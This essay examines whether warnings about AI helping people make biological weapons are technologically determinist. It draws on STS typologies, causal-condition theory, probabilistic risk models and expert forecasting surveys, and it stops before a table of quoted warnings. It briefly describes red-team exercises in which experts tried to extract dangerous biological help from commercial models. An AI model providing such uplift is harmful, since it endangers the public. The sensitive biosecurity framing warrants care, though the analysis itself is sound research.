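# Technological determinism and warnings about AI-enabled biological weapons

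## What technological determinism means and why AI warnings are accused of it

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, or that it shapes social outcomes largely regardless of human choices and institutions. Social scientists mostly apply the term to other people's beliefs rather than their own. Some now apply it to warnings about artificial intelligence, including the warning that AI systems could help someone make a biological weapon.

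The claim that AI lowers a barrier to making biological weapons is about one obstacle among several. It can be true even if no attack ever happens, because nobody wants to carry one out, or because those who do want to run out of money or get caught. The claim that AI will bring biological attacks is a forecast that treats attacks as following from the technology, without mentioning the people who would carry them out. Critics think that many published warnings amount to this forecast, however cautious their wording. Many AI-safety researchers, who study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, answer that they have claimed only that AI lowers a barrier. Each side may be right about different documents. They can also disagree about the same document without noticing that they are using "technological determinism" differently, since the term has at least half a dozen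 meanings in the literature.

The accusation comes mostly from science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make, use and spread scientific knowledge and technology. *The handbook of science and technology studies* covers topics ranging from the commercialisation of science to the role of experts and the public in technical decisions. STS scholars tend to see technology as sociotechnical, treating tools, skills, people and organisations as one system. *Addressing technological change* (Wajcman, 2002) says that the conditions in which people create and use a technology shape it, so technology and society are not separate spheres. Someone who holds this view will be suspicious of any claim that AI will cause a social catastrophe.

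### Two theses under one name

*Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), a critique of thinking within computing, defines technological determinism by combining two ideas. The first is that technology follows an internal logic of efficiency, and the second is that it acts on society from outside, forcing culture to adapt. These ideas are worth separating because a person can hold either without the other.

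The belief that technology shapes society is separate from the belief that particular inventions are inevitable. The historians Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx described determinism as the belief that an invention, once introduced, takes on a life of its own, which leaves open how the invention came about. Someone may think that the deliberate and expensive government project that produced nuclear weapons could easily have gone otherwise, and still think that the bomb transformed world politics. Someone else may believe that cheap gene sequencing was bound to arrive eventually, but that law, money and habit decide what hospitals do with it.

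Hess (2015), in *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism*, names two faults in determinist explanation that roughly match these two ideas. One is explaining a historical change by a single cause. The other is treating technology as an outside variable, without asking how society affected it. Hess also reports that the political theorist Langdon Winner accepted both criticisms but still thought it would be foolish to stop studying the large social effects of technologies.

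The distinction matters for biology. "Dangerous models are coming whatever anyone does" is a claim about how technology develops, while "Once such models exist, attacks will follow" is a claim about its effects on society. Anyone who asks AI companies to withhold a model or add safeguards has given up at least part of the first claim, since the request makes no sense if nobody can affect what comes next. They might still be determinists about effects. Héder (2021) discusses an intermediate position in *AI and the resurrection of Technological Determinism*: lock-in, where a limited set of actors can force later generations onto a particular technological path. On this view, technology is open to choice early on and much less so later, so how determinist one should be depends partly on timing.

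### The main typologies

In the early 1990s the political scientist Bruce Bimber sorted determinist accounts into three kinds. In nomological accounts, history is governed by laws, so a given technology leads to particular social changes regardless of what people want. In normative accounts, the cause lies in society. Technology appears to run on its own because people have stopped judging it by anything except efficiency or profit, and have left the decisions to engineers and markets. Accounts of unintended consequences are based on the fact that inventions have effects nobody planned.

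Bimber thought that only the nomological kind is really technological determinism. Normative accounts depend on a social attitude, which can change. Unintended consequences show that people lacked foresight, but they don't show that a law was at work. All three kinds appear in discussions of AI and biology. "If AI makes a weapon possible, someone will use it" is nomological. "Companies release models without checking them, because only speed counts" is normative, and the blame falls on companies. If someone misuses a tool that researchers built to design medicines, that is an unintended consequence.

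Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, says that hardly any scholars hold the nomological view and doubts that it exists outside popular media. The economist Robert Heilbroner, who is often accused of holding it, accepted the phrase "machines make history" only if readers kept in mind the socioeconomic meaning of "history". Winner and the French thinker Jacques Ellul, whom critics often class as strict determinists, were making the normative argument that technology gets out of hand because societies neglect to examine it politically. Wajcman, however, complained that social theory in 2002 still treated technology in a predominantly determinist way. The field therefore has no settled view of how common determinism is, which is a reason for care in applying the label to someone new.

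Smith and Marx offered a simpler division. Hard determinists believe technology can bring about social change by itself, while soft determinists see it as one cause among other social and cultural ones. Paragas and Lin (2016), in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, quote a version by the communication scholar David Gunkel that sounds more exact. He defines hard determinism as the view that technology is "the sufficient or necessary condition for social change", and soft determinism as the view that it is a key factor that may facilitate change.

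The "or" in Gunkel's version joins two very different claims. A sufficient condition guarantees the outcome, while a necessary condition must be present for the outcome to happen but may not produce it alone, as with oxygen in a house fire. AI is not even necessary for biological weapons, since states built them decades before chatbots existed. Saying that "AI lowers a barrier" implies neither that AI guarantees these weapons nor that they require it, so the claim is not hard determinism by Gunkel's definition. It matches the definition of soft determinism almost word for word, and critics are right to call it that. But soft determinism is a very mild view, held by almost everyone who thinks that technology has effects, including most STS scholars, so the accusation only has force if the critic means hard determinism.

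In *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008), a chapter in the STS handbook, the STS scholar Sally Wyatt classified determinism by how people use it. Some people use it to describe the world, as when a historian tells the story of an age through its machines. Others use it to justify a decision, as when a manager announces that new equipment has made job cuts unavoidable. Researchers may also use it as a method, starting from what a technology can do and working outwards, without assuming that other factors are unimportant. Wyatt's fourth category, also called normative, is the separation of technology from political accountability. Dotson includes the justifying kind in this category, on the grounds that a person who calls a change unavoidable is usually trying to close off a political argument.

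US Senate hearings show how technological determinism can be used as a justification. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the Senate's Oversight of AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 and finds that industry participants frequently suggested that the development of AI is unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal then argued that because it was inevitable, attempts to pause or curb AI were unfeasible. According to the study, this made the legislators' job easier, because they did not have to write laws to stop something they considered inevitable. Most warnings about biological weapons, by contrast, are meant to prompt action.

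Determinism is harder to judge in a study's method. Suppose a laboratory tests whether a model can answer difficult biology questions and reports the score. The testers started with the technology because they could measure it, and they have not yet addressed who would misuse the answers or whether anyone could. Whether the report is determinist depends on what the testers conclude from the score.

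### A critic's term, and a definition by degree

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who has since worked on AI governance, examined how scholars use the phrase "technological determinism" in his 2015 article *On Technological Determinism*. He searched for it on Google Scholar within each of three leading STS journals (*Science, Technology & Human Values*, *Social Studies of Science* and *Technology and Culture*) and reviewed the 20 highest-ranked results from each. He concluded that the phrase is mainly a critic's term, which writers use to dismiss certain kinds of claim.

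The sample suits that conclusion reasonably well because it comes from the journals of the field that does most of the criticising. The review is therefore good evidence about how STS scholars talk, but weak evidence about how engineers or officials do. It also can't show whether the dismissals were deserved, since a word used as an insult can still be accurate.

Dafoe wanted to rescue the idea, and proposed using the term for claims that place a *greater* emphasis on technology's autonomy and its power to shape society. This makes determinism a matter of degree. "AI will bring biological attacks" is strongly determinist, while "AI lowers a barrier" is only weakly so, and readers can debate where a given report falls without first deciding whether its author is a determinist. The drawback is that a scale has no natural point at which the criticism begins to apply, so someone still has to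 say how much emphasis is too much, and on what evidence.

Dafoe added that determinist accounts and constructivist accounts, which stress how social groups make a technology what it is, can each be valid within limits that depend mostly on the scale of analysis. At a small scale, a project succeeds or fails because of particular people, budgets and quarrels. Over a century and across many rival states, those particulars may matter much less, which Dafoe proposes is because military and economic competition limits everyone's choices. A warning about one group's plot therefore needs different evidence from a warning about the next fifty years, even if the two are worded identically.

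### The charge against warnings about AI

Technological determinism has usually been optimistic. *Technological Determinism* (2023) describes it as often a utopian view that equates technology with progress, and says it endures because it is simple and fits everyday experience, in which people buy and use devices with very little grasp of where they came from. AI fits that experience too. A warning about AI can make the same assumption that technology determines the outcome, but predict harm instead of progress.

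Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the most detailed recent accusation of determinism. He criticises scenarios of existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or its long-term future, especially those in which AI does its damage gradually. He examines two. Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes many smaller harms, including biosecurity threats, that accumulate until society collapses. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe people slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over human roles. Jedlička objects that in both scenarios each harm makes the next one worse, and nobody organises, resists or changes course. He finds this sociologically implausible because societies in trouble usually produce conflict and opposition.

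That is a fair criticism of a scenario, but it is less clear that it shows determinism. Kulveit and colleagues write of "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", and incentives are social. They leave out resistance, but they do not claim that machines determine the course of history. Jedlička seems aware of the difficulty, since he explains in a note that he also uses "determinism" in a methodological sense, to mean a way of building scenarios that favours technical momentum. In Wyatt's terms, this is a criticism of method, and an author can answer it by adding the missing people to the scenario.

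Jedlička also borrows an image from *War and Technology* (2016), in which the historian Alex Roland argues against determinism. Technology opens a door, and people decide whether to walk through it. AI-safety researchers, who are accused of determinism, say nearly the same thing when they talk about lowering a barrier. The remaining dispute is about how many people want to build biological weapons and what else stands in their way.

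*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) makes the broader political charge that the leading narratives about AI, including those about existential risk, present the technology's path as predetermined and so narrow the debate to extreme options. Here too, the determinist label fits some narratives better than others. According to the paper, advocates of reducing existential risk push for centralised control. People can have good reasons to dislike that remedy, but its advocates evidently think the technology can be controlled.

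A warning can be accused of technological determinism because of its wording alone. The 2026 Technology and Society essay *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* examines a video by Senator Bernie Sanders titled "AI could wipe out the working class". Sanders never uses the term "technological determinism". The "could" in his title allows that this might not happen, but the title doesn't mention anything the outcome depends on. Headlines about AI and biological weapons often have the same form.

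### Tools, skill and know-how

In biology, the charge more specifically targets the idea that a tool can replace a skilled person. Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and technology studies, criticised the story of a "biotech revolution" on these grounds before the debate turned to chatbots.

The warnings concern two kinds of AI system. Chatbots are general-purpose systems that answer questions in ordinary language, and the worry is that one might help someone with little training by explaining, planning or troubleshooting. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules or sequences. Predicting the shape of a protein is a common peaceful use. These tools may require considerable expertise, so a warning about one kind of system does not necessarily apply to the other.

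Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with an AI system over what the same person could do without it. If a chatbot helps a beginner repair a bicycle, but the beginner would have managed just as well with a library book, there is no uplift, however good the chatbot's advice was. Deskilling is a larger claim, that a technology lets less skilled people do what once required experts. Satellite navigation is a mild example, since it lets a newcomer drive across a city that taxi drivers once spent years learning. Uplift can occur without deskilling, as when an expert works faster with AI, or when a beginner improves a great deal but remains far below an expert.

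STS scholars doubt claims of deskilling because so much skill consists of tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people usually gain by practice or by working with others. It comes in three kinds. Weak tacit knowledge is what someone could write down but hasn't. For example, bakers may leave out of a recipe that their oven runs hot, because everyone in the kitchen knows. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. An apprentice who has read a perfect description of how dough feels when it is ready still has to knead a lot of dough to recognize the feeling. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group. A bakery's night shift gets the bread out on time because its members know who notices which problem and who deals with it, and no single baker could take that knowledge to a new job.

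A chatbot could plausibly supply the missing instruction about the oven. It is much less obvious how it would supply the manual skill or the night shift, so anyone who claims that AI turns novices into experts needs to say which of these it replaces.

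## How a conditional claim about capability differs from a determinist one

Even if a chatbot could replace some of the skill that biologists acquire in the laboratory, whether attacks would follow depends on what else an attack needs and how those things combine. Philosophers of causation have terms for this that make the difference between "AI lowers a barrier" and "AI will bring attacks" fairly exact.

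### Necessary, sufficient and contributing conditions

Most of what we ordinarily call causes are neither necessary for their effects, as oxygen is for a fire, nor sufficient for them.

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, imagined investigators who conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. They mean that the short-circuit, nearby inflammable material and the lack of a suitable sprinkler were together enough to start a fire, and that the other conditions would not have been enough without the short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. Nor was it sufficient by itself, since the house would not have burned without inflammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right spot. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition: an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is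 itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*.

In his formal definition, A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and some Y, "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, but neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X stands for the rest of the set of conditions that A completes, and Y for every other way of getting the same result.

For biological weapons, A might be competent help from an AI system. X would include a person who wants to cause an epidemic, the money and materials to do it, and the failure of anyone to stop them. Y would cover routes that need no AI, such as a state programme with its own scientists. "AI lowers a barrier" is a claim about A that can be true whether or not X is ever in place, whereas "AI will bring attacks" is a claim about P that assumes X. X includes absences, like the missing sprinkler, so an account of how an attack could happen is incomplete unless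 it mentions the defences that would have to fail.

Mackie pointed out that a causal question is incomplete until we know its background, which he called the causal field. "What causes influenza?" may be a question about human beings in general, or about why only some people fall ill when the virus is present. Much of the quarrel over AI looks like a disagreement about the field. A safety researcher who asks what stands in a determined attacker's way will probably answer "skill". A sociologist who asks why almost nobody with a biology degree has attacked anyone will probably answer "motive". Both can be right, but it is a mistake to apply an answer about determined attackers to the whole population.

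Mackie's conditions are either present or absent, but help from an AI system will usually improve someone's chances without determining the outcome. His scheme therefore needs the idea of a contributing condition, which makes an outcome more likely when enough of the other conditions hold. The claim that AI lowers a barrier is the claim that AI is a contributing condition.

### Risk as a product

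Once the conditions have probabilities, they multiply:

risk = chance of intent × chance of an attempt, given intent × chance of success at each stage, given success at the stages before it

The word "given" is needed because people who are good at one stage are likely to be good at the next. Each figure therefore has to be the chance of success among people who reached that stage, rather than among people in general.

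These numbers are invented and far too high for real life, but they keep the arithmetic easy. A deliberate epidemic might require five stages: someone wants to cause one, makes an attempt, draws up a workable plan, succeeds at the laboratory work, and gets past any defences. If each stage has a 50% chance, the chance of getting through all five is 3.1%. A chatbot that raises the chance of a workable plan to 90% would raise the total to 5.6%. But if the chance at any stage is zero, because nobody wants to cause an epidemic or the defences never fail, the total is zero with or without the chatbot.

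The chatbot has multiplied the total by 1.8, the same factor by which it improved the planning. That is a serious increase, although by far the most likely result is still no epidemic. Even a perfect planner could only have doubled the total. But if the chatbot also raised the laboratory work to 90%, the total would reach 10.1%, more than three times the starting point.

Anyone who thinks that attacks simply follow from the technology has to believe either that the other four chances in this calculation are already close to 100%, or that better planning raises them too, perhaps because people who discover that they can do something start wanting to do it. Both are claims about people and institutions. They might be true, but testing the chatbot's answers can't establish them.

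### Other things do not stay equal

The example changes one stage and holds the other four fixed. STS scholars have good grounds to object, because on a sociotechnical view a new tool also changes how people work, whom they ask for help and what they think they can manage. A novice who gets a fluent plan from a chatbot may go on to trust its advice about the laboratory work, some of which is wrong, and never consult the experienced colleague who would have spotted the mistake. If that cuts the chance of successful laboratory work from 50% to 25%, the overall chance of success is 2.8%, slightly lower than with no chatbot, despite the much better plan.

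Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes exercises in which Google and Anthropic challenged experts to get dangerous biological help from their models. The models generally made experts faster but confused novices through flattery, lack of detail and poor strategic judgement. The exercises covered only Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and later models may well confuse novices less.

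A modeller can reply that the product allows for this. Its terms are conditional probabilities, so the chance of successful laboratory work can differ with and without a chatbot. In the invented example, the chatbot helps the attacker on balance as long as that chance stays above about 28%, and an experiment could in principle show whether it does for real novices. Interactions can also increase the danger. A chatbot that makes people overconfident might make their laboratory work less likely to succeed but persuade many more of them to try.

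I think the reply succeeds for interactions that the modeller has thought of.

The model accounts less well for interactions that nobody has listed, and an STS scholar may doubt the list itself. If laboratory skill belongs to a group, an individual may have no fixed chance of success at "laboratory work". That is a reason to distrust a precise total, but it doesn't make the model determinist, because any term could turn out to be zero.

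### Published models of the pathway

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a detailed product of this kind for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. It covers one scenario, in which a "lone wolf" causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. A lone wolf here means up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. Righetti chose lone wolves partly because they are among the least able attackers today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference.

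The model has six quantities:

- the number of people with a given level of scientific education
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share whom someone would catch or stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of people the epidemic would kill

Righetti considered a future in which AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus, and helps to produce attack plans that a panel of experts judges satisfactory. Without new safeguards, Righetti estimated, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Eleven reviewers gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% for the present and 0.6% for that future. Six were subject experts and five were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

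Righetti's estimates are very uncertain. The 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% for the present and 0.15% to 13% for the future with AI, so the two overlap. History does little to narrow these ranges. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks have ever occurred, which makes it hard to tell whether knowledge is the real obstacle.

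Righetti's claim is conditional, and it includes the kind of interaction that the STS objection is about. In the AI scenario, the share of people without a doctorate in laboratory biology who would attempt an attack in a given year doubles, presumably because difficulty now deters people. Righetti mentions this deterrence as a common explanation for the rarity of such attacks. A critic could object that the doubling derives motive from capability, but the assumption is explicit and quantified, and Righetti put a version of the model online so that readers could try their own numbers. The model keeps the chance that an attack takes off, and the number of deaths if it does, the same in both scenarios.

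Many of the experts Righetti interviewed also rejected the idea of a single decisive barrier. They compared defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Removing one slice raises the risk of an attack, and raises it more if the others are weak, but does not make an attack certain.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws the pathway as a flowchart without probabilities. Developers release a biological design tool, a malicious person uses it to help design, produce and release something harmful, and people die. Chin writes that such capabilities "may or may not lead to harm" and discusses safeguards both before and after the tool's release, so this model is conditional too. But Chin classes the biological pathway as linear, and reserves feedback loops and cascading failures for other risks, such as gradual loss of control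 to AI systems. STS critics could fairly object that a linear diagram can't show how good advice at one step might cause a mistake at the next.

A diagram like Chin's lays out a pathway but not its likelihood, and readers can't tell from a model's test score alone which pathway the score bears on. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) therefore argued that determining whether AI increases biological risk requires both a sound account of how the harm would come about and a robust way to test that account.

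### Four questions for telling the claims apart

There is no standard test for whether a warning is determinist. The four questions below were devised for reading such warnings and are not an established method from the literature.

1. Does the claim treat the technology's arrival and spread as unstoppable?
2. Does it equate a test score with what people can do?
3. Does it ignore motive, or derive it from capability?
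4. Does it leave out defences and institutions?

The question about arrival is meant to identify the belief that technology develops by its own logic. A claim gets a "yes" only if it implies that no company, government or public could change the outcome. Predicting that a capability will exist by a certain date is not enough, since people also predict when a bridge will be finished while knowing that its completion depends on human decisions.

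Test scores should be considered separately because a model's performance can differ from a person's. Scale Labs, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and university researchers, found that non-experts with AI assistance outperformed trained experts on several benchmarks of complex biology tasks done on a computer. In a laboratory trial reported in 2026, access to chatbots gave novices no significant advantage. The computer tasks alone therefore don't show that novices can now do what experts do, because they leave out the laboratory work that the trial measured.

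A claim can get motive wrong by leaving it out, as if everyone able to cause an epidemic would do so, or by assuming that it appears once the means exist. The second assumption could be partly right, as in Righetti's model, but then the author should give some evidence for it. Defences and institutions include the police, companies that screen DNA orders, AI developers' safeguards, and hospitals and public health agencies that could contain an outbreak.

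Omitting a factor weakens a claim only if the claim depends on that factor. A report that a model answered 80% of a set of biology questions correctly does not have to discuss the police, but a prediction of attacks does, because police may prevent them.

A claim about AI and biological attacks can be determinist, conditional or unspecified. "AI will bring biological attacks, whatever governments do" is determinist, because it rules out that anything else could make a difference. "If a model gives novices reliable help, and nobody checks what they order, attacks become more likely" is conditional. "AI increases the risk of biological attack" is unspecified, because it names no conditions and either a determinist or a cautious modeller could have written it.

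"Unspecified" describes a claim's wording and doesn't imply that its author is a determinist. The author may state the conditions elsewhere in the document, which makes the document conditional even though its headline isn't. A conditional claim can still be incorrect, even if it names all its conditions, because its numbers may be badly wrong.

Conditional claims and claims that sound determinist can appear close together in the same text. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) explain why growing capabilities should worry us by writing that "more capable AI systems create larger-scale risks". It is unclear from that sentence alone whether the risks depend on what people do. Shortly afterwards they write that "a single motivated actor with AI assistance could potentially accomplish" what once took teams of experts and significant resources. This claim is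 conditional, because it requires a motivated person and is about what that person could do. They also write that the capabilities behind AI progress "inherently" create new kinds of risk, which leans towards determinism. Yet the abstract calls for coordination to bring about a good future, so they evidently don't think the outcome is fixed. A critic and a defender could each quote the chapter accurately and still disagree about whether it is determinist.

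### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) put numbers on several conditional claims. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They then asked how those estimates would change if large language models reached certain levels of ability.

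The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* included thirteen of these capability scenarios. In one scenario, AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well someone can troubleshoot virology experiments. In others, AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make a live virus. For these, the researchers also asked what would happen if safeguards were in place. AI companies would keep their most advanced models proprietary and make them harder to trick into giving forbidden answers, and the law would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

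| What the experts had to assume | Median estimate of yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing further (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The fall to 0.4% starts from the 1.25% in the scenario about non-experts, so the headline figures of 0.3%, 1.5% and 0.4% are not a single series. The 0.4% is not an estimate of what safeguards would do once AI had matched the virologists.

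The survey takes the ability as a supposition, and its safeguard scenarios assume that companies and governments can restrict access to it, so the survey does not treat the technology's spread as unstoppable. It covers defences very well, since they are part of the conditions and account for most of the difference between 1.25% and 0.4%. Its results show less about motive, because each respondent gave one number for the whole path from wanting to cause harm to 100,000 deaths. An expert who expected many incompetent attackers could have given the same answer as one who expected a few capable ones. Still, estimates this low make little sense unless most respondents thought that some condition besides the ability would usually be missing.

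The experts' answers about test scores are more troubling, because they gave about the same risk for an AI system that does well on a virology test as for one that has enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. The second condition is far stronger, because it concerns what people have managed to do. One explanation is that the experts took the test as a sign of practical ability. Williams and colleagues have since found that models had already passed the virology threshold by 2025, but the laboratory trial of models from the middle of that year found no significant benefit for novices.

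The survey's claim is conditional. A headline such as "Experts think AI makes a deadly epidemic five times more likely" would use the same numbers but leave out the condition.

### What expert judgement cannot show

These percentages are people's estimates, not observed frequencies. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But the researchers recruited partly from biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity, where people may be more worried than biologists in general. The superforecasters gave similar answers, which makes it less likely that recruitment explains the result. Righetti's model is weaker corroboration because Righetti was an author of both studies and built the model using data from a forecasting survey.

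An estimate of the risk if AI passes a test also differs from an estimate of how much risk the AI's ability causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* explains the difference with the sentence "If Solange was present, it was a good seminar". Solange's contributions may make seminars good, or she may say little but be good at choosing which ones to attend, in which case her presence is only evidence that a seminar was good. Most respondents did not expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030. When the researchers asked them to suppose that it had done so by early 2026, they may have imagined that AI was advancing unexpectedly fast in every field, and raised their risk estimates for that reason.

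In a later survey from the same institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the outcome of the laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with chatbots would complete all three core tasks, but only about 5% did. The virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, although the groups were small and the differences between them uncertain. Experts in the earlier survey had expected AI to do well on the virology test much later than it did. Forecasters in this one expected it to be much more useful in a laboratory than it was, and both mistakes matter for a risk estimate that starts from a test score.

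The same forecasters expected risk to rise less steeply than skill. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which novices with chatbots succeeded five times as often as novices without. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. Mackie's "or Y" would lead us to expect this, because the survey counted accidental releases as human-caused, and neither a laboratory accident nor a state programme depends on whether novices have become more skilful.

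Agreement among forecasters is weak evidence that they are right. In the first round of that survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. The range narrowed after the forecasters learned the trial's results, but they had also seen one another's answers, which can make estimates converge whether or not they become more accurate.

Waiting won't settle the matter soon either. If the true risk of such an epidemic in 2028 is 0.3%, there is a 99.7% chance that the year will pass without one, and if the risk is 1.5%, the chance is still 98.5%. A year without an epidemic would therefore barely favour the lower estimate.

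## The synthetic biology debate in which the charge took shape

The dispute over AI and biological weapons repeats much of an earlier one about synthetic biology, a field that emerged at the start of this century with the stated aim of making biology easier to engineer. Its founders wanted to assemble standard biological parts into living systems that would work as designed. If this made biology easier for students and small companies to engineer, it might do the same for terrorists. American officials took that possibility seriously after the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that killed five people that autumn.

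### Revolution or evolution

In 2002 virologists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had made a working poliovirus without starting from a natural virus. They used published genetic information and materials that anyone in the field could buy. Members of Congress responded with a resolution expressing "serious concern" that instructions for making the virus had been published.

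Kathleen Vogel thought officials were drawing the wrong lesson from experiments like this. In *Framing biosecurity*, Vogel (2008) argued that a "biotech revolution" model of biological threats had come to dominate policy since 2001, and that it drew attention away from other factors that matter in assessing a threat. She offered a sociotechnical model as an alternative.

Vogel described the two models most fully in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, which she wrote for a CIA journal in 2013. She wrote that people who hold the revolution model assume that biotechnology follows "a fixed linear or exponential technological trajectory", that "technology is the primary driver", and that states and terrorists "will readily exploit" whatever it offers. She was therefore accusing her opponents of both halves of technological determinism, the claim about how technology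 develops and the claim about what it does to society.

Vogel preferred a "biotech evolution" model, in which money, law, institutions and laboratory practice all affect what becomes of an invention. The model drew on decades of case studies, which found that the few biotechnologies to succeed had typically taken 35 years to mature. She acknowledged that those studies followed commercial products. An attacker doesn't need a product to be safe, legal or profitable, as a company does, so 35 years may be a poor guide to how long a weapon would take to develop.

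The revolution model is also an opponent's description, and it is hard to find anyone who held all of it. Vogel's *Intelligent assessment* (2013), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, attributed it to the US intelligence and policy communities in general. But James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence and an official she quotes, told the Senate only that discoveries in the life sciences spread "globally and rapidly". That is a claim about who has the knowledge and doesn't predict what they will do with it.

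Vogel had better evidence about what the agencies focused on. In 2006 the US intelligence community created a group of outside experts to advise on biological threats, and she found no indication that it included historians or social scientists. An agency that consults only biologists will hear mostly about biology, whether or not its staff believe that technology determines the course of history. Vogel has since made a similar complaint in *AI and bio-threat assessments* about the attention that AI technology receives.

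### Skill that nobody wrote down

Vogel interviewed the scientists behind the poliovirus experiment. They had bought the materials fairly easily, but one preparation delayed them until they learned to judge by eye and feel when it was ready. This skill is somatic tacit knowledge, like the baker's feel for dough, and the published protocols did not mention it. Other people with free access to the materials and the written instructions have since tried to repeat the experiment, and have failed because they lacked the skill. Even polio virologists have found it difficult to acquire.

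For *Revolution versus evolution?* (2014), she interviewed specialists in other parts of synthetic biology. According to *The Devil's in the Details*, an account from her university, NC State, she asked what they needed to know to do their work and did not ask about security. That was sensible, because people describing how they work have less reason to exaggerate or downplay a danger. Experienced specialists told her they often had trouble repeating findings in their own fields.

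These interviews are strong evidence that publishing an experiment does not enable every reader to repeat it. They are weaker evidence about the future, because the Stony Brook scientists described what one method required in 2002, and a later method might avoid the awkward step. Vogel did not claim to have settled that question. She found very little research on the hands-on training that synthetic biology experiments require, and she wrote that the threats officials described "should raise concerns".

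### The five "myths"

In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) extended the criticism to the whole policy debate. All three were social scientists at King's College London who had spent years attending meetings on synthetic biology, biological weapons or both, and they drew their main findings from what they heard there. They then reviewed reports, articles and websites, mostly to confirm their hypotheses and to find statements they could quote, since many of the meetings had been private. They discussed a draft with 23 scientists, policy experts, journalists and social scientists at a one-day workshop in February 2014.

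This method is useful for learning how people in a field talk to one another, which official documents often conceal. It is less useful for showing how many of them hold a view. The authors chose the quotations as illustrations, and readers have to trust their account of the private meetings.

They identified five "myths":

- Synthetic biology is deskilling biology and making it easier for terrorists to exploit.
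- It has produced a do-it-yourself biology community that could offer terrorists knowledge and tools.
- Cheaper DNA synthesis will make it easier for terrorists to create dangerous agents.
- Synthetic biology could produce radically new pathogens.
- Terrorists want biological weapons in order to cause mass casualties.

Jefferson and colleagues write that the word "myth" is "not intended here to imply falsity" and that they are not arguing that there is no threat, so anyone who cites their paper as proof that the danger is imaginary has misread it. In a companion paper, *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) explain that each myth contains some truth, and that they call it a myth because people treat it as too obvious to need evidence. They do consider the myths misleading, and object above all to the assumption that the required skills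 will "necessarily" become accessible to people with no training. Their complaint is a charge of determinism because it targets that "necessarily".

Their evidence against deskilling comes largely from watching beginners. In the iGEM competition, teams of undergraduates design biological systems and try to make them work in living cells. One student had hoped to do laboratory work but gave up after a few weeks because the project was too short to learn the basics and then apply them. A researcher who followed two teams saw experiments fail repeatedly and found that a standard part that worked in one laboratory might not work in another. Amateurs in Manchester found that the hardest part of a simple exercise was measuring tiny amounts of liquid, a skill that the more experienced among them said had taken weeks to learn.

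This is strong evidence against the claim that anyone can now engineer biology. But the students had a few months and the amateurs had their spare time, so their troubles show that the skills are slow to learn, not that someone with years to spend couldn't learn them. The observations also date from around 2009 to 2013, while many of the statements that Jefferson and colleagues criticise are predictions about later years.

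Jefferson and colleagues' case about motive is weaker. They count three confirmed terrorist attempts to use biological agents against people, and describe all three as small events intended to cause panic and disruption. That description fits the Oregon cult that made people ill in 1984 to keep them from voting, but it badly fits the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had a well-equipped laboratory and made repeated attempts in Tokyo. Jefferson and colleagues themselves explain that these attempts harmed nobody because Aum's methods failed. A low death toll can result from incompetence as well as modest aims, so Aum is good evidence that skill is a barrier, but not that terrorists have no interest in mass killing.

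### The quoted warnings

The table gives six of the statements that Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris quote in the two papers. One is from *What rough beast?* (Mukunda, Oye and Mohr, 2009), an article on synthetic biology and security by two political scientists and a chemist.

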